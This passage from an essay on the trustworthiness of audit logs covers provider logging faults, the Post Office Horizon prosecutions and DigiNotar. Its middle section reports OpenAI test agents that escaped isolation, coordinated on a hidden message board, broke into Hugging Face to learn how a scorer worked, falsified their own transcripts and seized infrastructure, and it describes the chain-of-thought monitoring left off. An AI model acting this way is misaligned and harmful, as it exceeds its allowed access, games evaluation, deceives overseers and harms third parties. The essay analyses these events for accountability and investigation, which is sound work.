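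The Copilot gap was one of three separate logging faults that came to light at two large providers between July 2025 and February 2026. People outside the provider reported each one. These cases do not give a failure rate, because the count omits faults that nobody noticed. Datadog has a commercial interest in the subject, though Microsoft confirmed the original fault. Where the causes are public, they were ordinary, and any company that reorganises its software could make the same mistake as OpenAI.

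Korman and the Datadog researchers knew what the log should contain because they had performed the actions themselves. A regulator who receives a log of other people's actions rarely has that knowledge. Such tests also go out of date quickly. A certificate based on Datadog's October retest would have been wrong by mid-November.

### What would have revealed the gaps

An alert for drops in log volume would probably have caught OpenAI's fault within days if it counted each type of event separately. A total count would have hidden part of the drop, because other types still arrived. The provider also has to run the alert itself, since a small customer may go weeks without deleting a key and would see nothing odd in an empty log. OpenAI has since added such alerts.

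A failure at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, shows the value of working alerts. On 1 April 2026, its audit log service lost contact with its database for 28 minutes. GitHub (2026) reported that an alert reached staff after six minutes and that all the delayed events arrived later, leaving the log complete.

Alerts for drops in log volume would have helped much less with Copilot. If the entries existed and lacked only the file names, the number of entries would not have fallen. Microsoft could have tracked the share of entries that listed no files, but many conversations use no files, and after a year the higher share caused by the fault would have looked normal.

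Independent counts are more reliable because they do not depend on a change over time. OpenAI's customers can list their current keys through another part of its API, and each key created since the log was switched on should have a matching "created" entry. A customer who made this comparison in January would have found the fault. The comparison would still have missed a key that someone created and deleted between two checks. Numbering events where they happen, before they are sent to the log, also helps, though not immediately. OpenAI's faulty service sent nothing for the affected actions, so no gap in the numbers would have appeared until the first event after the fix.

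The strongest check is a second record that another party keeps. OpenAI now advises affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management records for the missing months. A company whose staff must file a ticket before creating a key could compare the tickets with the rebuilt log and recover some of the names. The help page also advises customers to export and store copies of the log, which protects against later loss or alteration, but any entries missing from the original will also be missing from the copies.

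Sometimes the only record to compare with the log is the customer's own experience. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Service account API keys silently disappearing*, a user reported that a key had stopped working twice without any deletion entry in the log. The user had reason to check only because a program had broken. Nothing connects this to the November fault, and the user may have overlooked another explanation.

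Customers had no outside record of Copilot reading a file, because the file, the request and the reply were all on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft also designed the log to record such a reading only as part of the conversation with Copilot, without the separate "file accessed" entry that appears when a person opens the document. A second entry from the file store, naming Copilot as the reader, would have let customers compare the two. Microsoft does keep other records of Copilot conversations, including a copy in each user's mailbox. A summary in that copy might reveal which document it came from, but an investigator would still be checking one Microsoft record against another.

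## Records the operator could change: the Post Office Horizon system

The logs at Microsoft and OpenAI lost entries by accident. At the British Post Office, the company that kept the records could also rewrite them, and criminal courts relied on those records. They came from Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from late 1999. ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, designed and ran it. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract, entered every Post Office sale in Horizon. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or fraud.

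Fujitsu operated Horizon, and the courts had the job of verifying its records. The Post Office accused people on the basis of records it could not fully check.

### From the counter to the audit store

More than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. The High Court judge's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) describes how Horizon recorded a sale. If a customer paid a gas bill and bought stamps, the sub-postmaster pressed icons on a screen, and Horizon put both items in one "basket". The payment had to match the total, and Horizon was supposed to save either the whole basket or none of it. Until 2010, the branch terminal saved the basket on its own disc and sent copies to data centres in Bootle and Wigan, where another program passed a copy to a separate audit store. After 2010, branches no longer kept the data. Horizon sent baskets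 to a central database and copied them to the audit store overnight.

Every four or five weeks, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If money was missing, Horizon would not open the next accounting period until the sub-postmaster paid the difference or asked for time to pay. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, and its chief architect told the court that this was deliberate.

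The audit store held the fullest record, including every key pressed in the branch. The system wrote each entry once, and nobody was supposed to change it afterwards. Only Fujitsu could retrieve these records, so the Post Office had to send it a request, and beyond a yearly allowance each request cost hundreds of pounds. Sub-postmasters could print a log of their own transactions on till roll, but only for the previous 42 days (later 60).

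The main ruling, *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019), found that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It instead used data from its own management systems, such as Credence. In 2012 the Credence data for a branch in Lepton indicated that the sub-postmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment, so the Post Office charged him for it. He paid but denied the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster was right.

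The Post Office argued that it would be disproportionate to open the audit store for every correction. Fraser agreed about routine corrections, which in many years numbered over 100,000. But he saw no good reason to skip the check when the Post Office was suspending, dismissing or prosecuting someone.

### Faults in the figures

Some of Horizon's bugs were very simple. In 2003 a sub-postmaster tried to reverse a cash delivery that he had entered under the wrong heading. The software added the amount instead of subtracting it, and the branch showed a discrepancy of £27,820. At Dungannon in 1999, an interim report left out some payments and showed a discrepancy of £43,000. The Post Office corrected the accounts in both cases. Another bug, named after the Callendar Square branch, stayed in the system for about five years. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that the problem "affects a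 number of sites most weeks".

The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs causing lasting errors in branch accounts. Its barrister still suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to have a bug cause a loss in the branch. Fraser disagreed. The comparison also doesn't show whether a bug caused the shortfall in a particular branch. Horizon handled about six million transactions a day, so an error rate of one in a million would still mean six errors a day. The Post Office chose whom to prosecute by looking at branches with unexplained shortfalls, which is where any errors would show up.

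Fraser concluded that there was a material risk that Horizon had caused a given shortfall between 2000 and 2017. He did not decide what caused any individual claimant's loss, and he accepted the experts' view that the version in use since 2017 was relatively robust.

Much of this evidence came from Fujitsu's internal fault reports, thousands of which the claimants' expert read. Staff wrote the reports for each other and were often frank. But some reports ended with a code for a mistake by the sub-postmaster, even though staff had ruled that out. Fujitsu handed over another 5,000 records of known errors in September 2019, months after the trial ended.

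### Entries that Fujitsu could insert

The other dispute was whether Fujitsu could change a branch's records from outside. Richard Roll, a former member of its support team, testified that he had inserted transactions into branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses replied in writing that this was impossible, and the Post Office's expert reported that he had "established" that such entries would be visible to the branch. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses accepted that Roll was correct. The chief architect then confirmed that an inserted entry would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it.

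Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent, and that this access had affected the reliability of some branch accounts. Sub-postmasters saw the Post Office's own corrections on screen and could accept or question them, but Fujitsu's insertions required no acceptance. The Post Office had made misleading public statements about this access, which Fraser attributed to Fujitsu keeping the extent of its powers secret.

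Fujitsu had no log of its staff's privileged access before 2009. From then until July 2015 the log recorded when staff signed on and off but not what they did, and the experts agreed that even the later logs were not useful evidence. Between 2009 and 2019 staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times, about once every working day. The whole support team had this role for years, although Fujitsu's internal documents recorded that they should not have. The auditors Ernst & Young criticised the lack of control in 2011.

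Fujitsu's witnesses described this access as support work. Most of it may well have been honest repairs, but Fujitsu had no records to prove that. An adequate log would have protected the company as well as the sub-postmasters.

Fraser treated the audit store as the best evidence available, but he noted gaps and duplicates among its entries. Like a hash chain, the store would also have preserved any false entry that reached it by the normal route.

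### The convictions and the inquiry

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, began hearing evidence in 2022. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first part of his final report, which covers the human impact and compensation. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, Williams found that prosecutors had charged about 1,000 people and that only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted. About 236 went to prison. He also found that Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs, that Post Office officials should have known, and that managers at both companies "maintained a fiction" that the data were accurate.

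In 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing convictions, so people did not have to appeal one by one. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee counted 611 convictions quashed under that Act. By 31 January 2026, victims had received about £1.44 billion, while 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Another 174 had not answered letters from the Ministry of Justice about their convictions. The committee also said that Capture, an accounting program that preceded Horizon, may have led to more miscarriages of justice.

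Williams has been slower to report on the rest of the story. In 2026 the website Post Office Scandal said in *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* that the remaining volume would appear in September at the earliest and probably later. The police are waiting for it before they recommend charges. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported 53 people of interest, 13 of whom police had interviewed under caution. The police aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but that depended on roughly doubling the size of their team.

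### The presumption that the computer was right

A change in the law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly at the time. Counsel magazine's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that this became difficult as computer evidence multiplied. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament did so in 1999, just as Horizon was reaching the branches. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

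In principle, a defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly by producing evidence of a fault. But Fujitsu held the fault reports and the audit data, and for many years nobody had logged what its staff did. A sub-postmaster had only a memory of the day and perhaps a few weeks of till roll. Prosecutors are supposed to disclose material that helps the defence, but the Post Office did not disclose what it knew about the faults, and defendants could hardly ask for fault reports they didn't know existed. It took a lawsuit by hundreds of people to get those documents into court. City AM reports that the Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

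The case for the presumption is practical, since most computer records are accurate and courts could not function if an engineer had to vouch for every phone bill. Section 69 alone probably would not have protected the sub-postmasters. A prosecutor could have satisfied it with a statement from a Fujitsu engineer, and written statements that Fujitsu's engineers gave the High Court in 2019 turned out to be wrong. An engineer's assurance would be less likely to satisfy a test that required the fault reports and access logs.

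Reform has been slow. In November 2020, nine lawyers, computer scientists and other experts sent the Ministry of Justice proposals it had asked for, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), a post from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London. More than four years later, the ministry asked for the public's views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after the minister hinted at a possible compromise, and that she asked for one at the Bill's next stage. The presumption was still in force at the time.

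### How far Horizon resembles an AI log

The opening example most resembles Horizon in that the lender keeps the log and the applicant suffers if it is wrong. The lender's administrators may have privileged access like that of Fujitsu's staff, and the same reasons to use it for repairs. Even when the system is an AI model, conventional software writes its log, so a bug in that software or an undisclosed correction can do the same damage as in a branch account.

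An AI operator would usually have a more direct reason to alter its log, because it would be producing the log to defend itself. The Post Office used Horizon's records to accuse other people, and it is hard to see what Fujitsu's engineers stood to gain from a false shortfall in a village branch.

Horizon was also easier to check than an AI system. Its calculations were mostly addition and subtraction, so someone could find the right answer by redoing the sum or counting the cash. Banks and utilities kept their own records of many transactions, though errors in those records sometimes caused discrepancies too. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and often they can't be checked by redoing a sum. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the ministry's request for views, argue that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for AI systems whose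 outputs are probabilities. Asking whether such a system was "operating properly" is less useful because it can run exactly as designed and still be wrong about a person.

Sub-postmasters had been in the branch, so they could say that they never reversed a particular payment. A loan applicant lacks this advantage because they do not know what the lender's AI did with their application.

### A signed copy in every branch

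Until 2010 every branch held a copy of its own data, but on terminals that Fujitsu could access. Each sub-postmaster could instead have had a small device that Fujitsu could not operate, with its own signing key. The sub-postmaster would have approved each basket on the device, which would have signed the entry together with the hash of the previous entry. Both the branch and Fujitsu would have kept the signed entries.

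This would have answered the question about integrity very well. If Fujitsu altered a payment, the signature would no longer match, and if it inserted one, there would be no signature. The sub-postmaster could not change past entries either, because Fujitsu would hold the same signed entries. That matters because some shortfalls may have been thefts, which the Post Office had a legitimate interest in catching. The device would have to require deliberate approval for each signature, because if the terminal could trigger it automatically, Fujitsu could have obtained signatures for its own insertions.

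For the same reason, the copy would have helped show whether every change passed through the branch. Any repair Fujitsu made without the branch's approval would have stood out, so Fujitsu would have had to ask for approval first.

Signed records would help with only some missing entries. One witness, Mr Latif, moved £2,000 from one terminal to another and saw it disappear from Horizon. A signed record of the transfer would have given him evidence beyond his own word. But a sale that the terminal never sent to the device, or that an assistant forgot to enter, would be missing from both copies.

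The copy would not have shown which version of Horizon was running, and the system had 19,842 software release notes. But the copy could have exposed some of the bugs. At Dungannon the transactions were intact and only the report was wrong, so anyone who added up the signed entries would have found that the £43,000 was not missing. The copy might not have exposed the 2003 reversal error, because the device might have signed the doubled amount, and the sub-postmaster would have had to notice the error on the device's screen.

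Signed entries also would not have settled whether anyone had behaved badly. They record what the branch entered into Horizon, and cash can also go missing because an assistant gives the wrong change or a thief steals from the till. If both sides had agreed on the figures, though, the Post Office would have had to prove a theft with evidence about the cash and the person it accused.

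## Investigating OpenAI's agents from OpenAI's own records

The sub-postmasters needed a lawsuit to get Fujitsu's fault reports into court. OpenAI had to explain a serious incident in the summer of 2026, and it let outside researchers into its offices eight days after announcing the incident. The researchers read records that outsiders almost never see, but OpenAI supplied those records and could remove passages from the published findings.

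In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and some got around the isolation, improvised a message board on an internal server and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July and took credentials, internal data and source code. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

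### Two investigations that turned out to be one

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion from its own logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and worked out that autonomous AI agents ran all of it, but it could not tell from its logs which model was involved or who was running it. It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download, but both guesses were wrong.

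OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and they decided they did not need to stop it. After a server failed in early July, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They replaced the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face about the attack, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

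Three days later, the two companies found that their investigations overlapped. A new alert on 19 July had led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had stored with another company, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in at Hugging Face. It said its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

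This match is strong evidence because each company had found its half separately, and credentials are long strings that two lists would not share by chance. The match also meant that OpenAI could no longer have kept the incident to itself, since another company held records of it. But the match only linked the two incidents and did not show that either company's records were complete. The public also knows the details of the match mainly from OpenAI.

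Hugging Face later published a longer timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The count starts two days before OpenAI's date for the breach, probably because it includes the agents' preparations. Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from logs on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that the agents had used. OpenAI could not have edited those logs, but the agents might have been able to.

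Fortune (2026) quotes Carreira of Hugging Face, the victim, as saying that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face had no reason to play down the damage, so this is better evidence that the agents held back than the same statement from OpenAI would be.

The logs were poor evidence of the agents' motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI's report says the same. But the outside researchers, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers, and that most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make the answers look legitimate. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly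 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and the researchers did not have time to check its work closely.

### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers were two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

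The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

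It also covered only 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first message boards, which agents had started in May, and a further break-in on 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Even within the agreed dates, the researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server. OpenAI says the replacement erased the earlier messages, but it also says in its technical report that staff had preserved the old server's storage, so copies may still exist.

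The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, which the researchers pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask OpenAI's staff to retrieve data for them. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although it had agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and general terms of the arrangement.

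### Checking for missing transcripts

Investigators cannot tell from a set of transcripts how many others exist. On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI's staff had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the researchers compared the transcripts with the message board. An agent must have written each message, so a complete set should include a transcript of each message being written.

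The researchers drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find who had written only three of them. OpenAI looked harder and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages. It concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The shortfall does not look deliberate, since OpenAI confirmed it and then supplied more data. But anyone who had accepted the first set of transcripts as complete would have missed most of the relevant activity.

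For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. The researchers already had some of these 1,196 transcripts. They repeated the test with 100 new messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more, but could not trace the remaining one.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample supports this, because if one message in twenty had come from a missing agent, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one such message only about 4% of the time. But many transcripts had gaps or broke off early, so the researchers could read only a little over 90% of the activity.

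Readers cannot check all of this from the published report. For example, the researchers first calculated that the agents' systems had lost 7.5% of their activity when they reset. They then lowered the estimate to 3 or 4%, but OpenAI removed the reasons from the report as confidential.

More importantly, the test can only detect missing agents that posted on this message board. Agents also communicated in other places, and an agent that worked alone would leave no message to trace. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the improvised communication that passed through that server. The researchers thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not investigate it carefully.

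The other limit is that both collections came from OpenAI. If someone had removed an agent's transcript and all its messages, the test would not have detected it. Removing them without leaving traces would have been difficult, because the agents constantly answered each other and replies to the deleted messages would have remained. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction. A deliberate omission is therefore unlikely, but that conclusion rests partly on OpenAI's own attestation.

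The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not restore them with the time and computing power available, so the researchers found moments when an agent had learned the real time, such as by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The test drew more heavily on stretches of transcript with many known times, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates matched them to within a few minutes.

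Hugging Face's records provided a check independent of OpenAI. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July. In the transcripts, agents still running that day found that their stolen credentials had stopped working.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The detected cases were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests they were interested in falsifying transcripts because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to look through their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

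At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The researchers found that this reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer, and they saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. This offers limited reassurance to a human auditor, because software often reads the records first, and a record that fools the software may never reach a person.

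The researchers could not rule out several more serious possibilities:

- Agents may have falsified transcripts more extensively, in ways that left no trace.
- Agents may have deleted or edited parts of a transcript afterwards. Many tried, and the researchers found no successful attempt.
- Agents may have changed the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July they had administrator access to the system that ran the server.

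The researchers considered all of these unlikely. If agents had learned to erase evidence completely, the researchers would have expected to find some moderately skilled attempts as well, and they found only crude ones. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the search being good. The AI-run search behind the 7% figure missed at least one case the researchers already knew about, and the true share is probably somewhat higher. An earlier search for deceptive behaviour had missed the falsified transcripts. The researchers discovered them only on the third visit, so a report based on the two days originally planned would have left them out.

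Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's ranking, a log that the provider controls should at least resist manipulation by the agent, and OpenAI's transcripts did not fully do so. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when they were recorded. To detect the false entries, an investigator would need a second record of what the agent's computer did, made somewhere the agent could not reach.

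OpenAI's account of the tampering is hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to erase or alter their records, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors read different logs from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the researchers. OpenAI does not explain the difference in its report. The researchers had not seen that report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

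### A participant as the analyst

Most transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not have read them in six days. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, sort the messages and write up what it found, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

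The researchers describe several of the model's mistakes. It left out a large amount of data from a draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful action a harmless-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second analysis, the model suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

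They saw no evidence that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. They checked its work by hand where they could, but the extracts often made little sense without the surrounding transcript, so they had to accept much of what it told them.

Hugging Face had a similar problem with the volume of its logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the request because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which kept the evidence in-house. GLM-5.2 can also make mistakes, but it had played no part in the incident. An outside investigator would benefit from the same arrangement. At a minimum, a second model from another developer could repeat the most important searches, and people could then review the cases where the two models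 disagreed.

### The monitoring that was not running

In the products OpenAI sells, classifiers try to block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and in some cases a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. The ExploitGym agents ran without these safeguards. OpenAI had a reason to omit at least the classifiers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength and blocking hacking requests would have prevented that.

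The most important missing control was probably chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misconduct. OpenAI had been doing this for some time, but mainly for its staff's coding agents and not for research tests such as ExploitGym. It has since extended the monitoring to training and testing, and claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

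The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their actions quite openly. When one found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" But only OpenAI can test the claim, and OpenAI has improved its searches for this kind of behaviour by studying this incident. Catching a known case after the fact is easier than catching a new one as it happens. An alert also has to lead to action, and in June staff investigated one and let the test continue.

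OpenAI did have a programme for monitoring its agents' reasoning, but it had not connected the monitor to the agents in this case, so they did not need to bypass it. If a regulator had asked in June whether OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning, OpenAI could honestly have said yes. To discover the gap, the regulator would have had to ask which agents were monitored, and then for proof that the monitor had run on each of them. Verifying a rules engine requires the same kind of proof, that every action passed through the rules.

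The public record also contains little about what the agents had been told to do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompt and did not answer her question about this. The outside researchers say the agents were told to use one specified software flaw and would fail if they used another method. Readers cannot check that summary against the prompt, but at least it comes from someone other than OpenAI.

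### How independent the investigation was

Critics, many of them writing online, objected to nearly every term of the arrangement. They thought that the range of dates and questions was too narrow, that three people working for six days were not enough, and that the analysis should not have depended on a model involved in the incident. Their most serious objection was that OpenAI could remove text from the report and will decide whether METR gets access after the next incident. One critic compared the arrangement with investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, and argued that if AI companies will not accept that degree of outside scrutiny, the law should require it.

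Wijk and colleagues answer part of this in a footnote. They write that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their factual claims and conclusions, and say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request.

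In the footnote, the researchers openly concede much of what the critics allege. Readers now know that a wish to keep companies cooperative shaped the text, but not which sentences. But the report includes much that OpenAI would presumably have preferred to leave out, including the falsified transcripts and the weakness of the first set of data. The marked redactions mostly concern numbers, training methods and technical details. OpenAI allowed only thirty of the more than one hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the private version, and the researchers label the rest as paraphrases.

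The researchers' right to describe the limits of their data seems to have helped them get better access. On 3 August they asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could say clearly what was missing. OpenAI accepted because collecting more would take time. In their next draft, the researchers warned that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days after receiving it, OpenAI confirmed the problem and invited them back to study a fuller set. The researchers don't claim that the warning caused the change, but the timing suggests that it contributed.

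METR had published a more ambitious plan shortly before its researchers first arrived, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would track incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or at least closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The OpenAI investigation met only some of these proposals.

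| Access that METR proposed | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for analysis, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
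| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreement |
| Ablation tests, which retrain a model without some of its data to see what changes | Outside the agreement |

The missing items matter most for explaining why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI reports that it reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents increased during training. It says this happened partly because training rewarded such behaviour. No outsider has been able to test that explanation, though OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident partly depends on it.

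Investigators could run the main model to test whether it behaves the same way again, but neither that nor interviews would show whether they had received every transcript from July. To check that, they would need records that OpenAI could not have changed after the event, or records that someone else had made. Hugging Face kept its own logs of the systems the agents attacked, but the break-in on 19 July involved OpenAI's own infrastructure, so no outside victim could supply comparable logs. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but readers still depend on OpenAI's report for what happened that day.

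## Public tamper-evident logs: DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

OpenAI's researchers could not rule out that agents had changed the message board before OpenAI copied it, because the board and the copy were both on OpenAI's systems. Investigators at DigiNotar, a Dutch company, faced a worse version of this problem in 2011, because an intruder had taken control of the servers that held the company's logs.

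DigiNotar sold website certificates, which are digital files that tie a website's name to a public key. When someone visits their bank's website, the bank's server presents its certificate, and the browser uses the key in it to check that it has reached the real bank before setting up an encrypted connection. The browser accepts the certificate only if a certificate authority it trusts has signed it. Before signing, the authority should check that the applicant controls the name. The browser or operating system comes with a list of trusted authorities. Any of them can sign a certificate for any website, so one hacked authority endangers websites that have never dealt with it.

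### Logs on servers the intruder controlled

DigiNotar hired Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, to investigate, and the Dutch interior ministry later took over the investigation. The final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traced the first break-in to 17 June 2011. The intruder reached the network with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when its staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the back office's records and found some certificates with no matching record. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find, and by the end of July they believed the incident was over.

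On 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted on a Google support forum that his Chrome browser had blocked Google's website. Chrome had an extra check for Google's certificates, and it had rejected one issued by DigiNotar. For weeks someone had been using that certificate to intercept traffic between Iranian users and Google, which probably exposed emails and login details. DigiNotar's service for checking whether certificates were still valid had received queries about this one from 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. DigiNotar's staff searched their own software for the certificate but did not find it.

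The logs were not enough to establish what had happened. The intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers and had full administrator rights, and the logging program ran on those servers. The software could check the integrity of its log files, and only two files failed. The files that passed included those of the server that issued government certificates, where someone, presumably the intruder, had switched off logging for eight hours on 2 July.

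Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates in the logs but could recover only 333 of them. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no log entry or certificate, and could not tell whether these came from more false certificates or from software errors. The serial number of the Google certificate survived only in a deleted file that the investigators recovered. They noted that the intruder might have copied the logs and databases, issued more certificates and then restored the copies, which would have removed all the evidence. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that they could not infer from the absence of suspicious entries that nothing had happened.

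This uncertainty meant that nobody could trust any certificate from the affected authorities. The intruder could have issued false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so nobody could tell them apart. Software makers removed DigiNotar's authorities from their trusted lists, and the company went bankrupt.

Fox-IT made one exception, for the authority that issued certificates for card payments. Its signing key worked only after someone inserted a smartcard, and DigiNotar reported that this card had stayed in a vault throughout the break-in. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had inserted the other cards. A handwritten list of those times might have been better evidence than the server logs, because the intruder could not have edited it.

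Fox-IT recommended putting logs on a separate server, if necessary behind a gateway that lets data through in only one direction. That would have protected entries from the intruder once they reached the server. But DigiNotar would have run that server too, so the browser makers would still have had to trust DigiNotar's account of what was on it.

### Why a hash chain needs an outside copy

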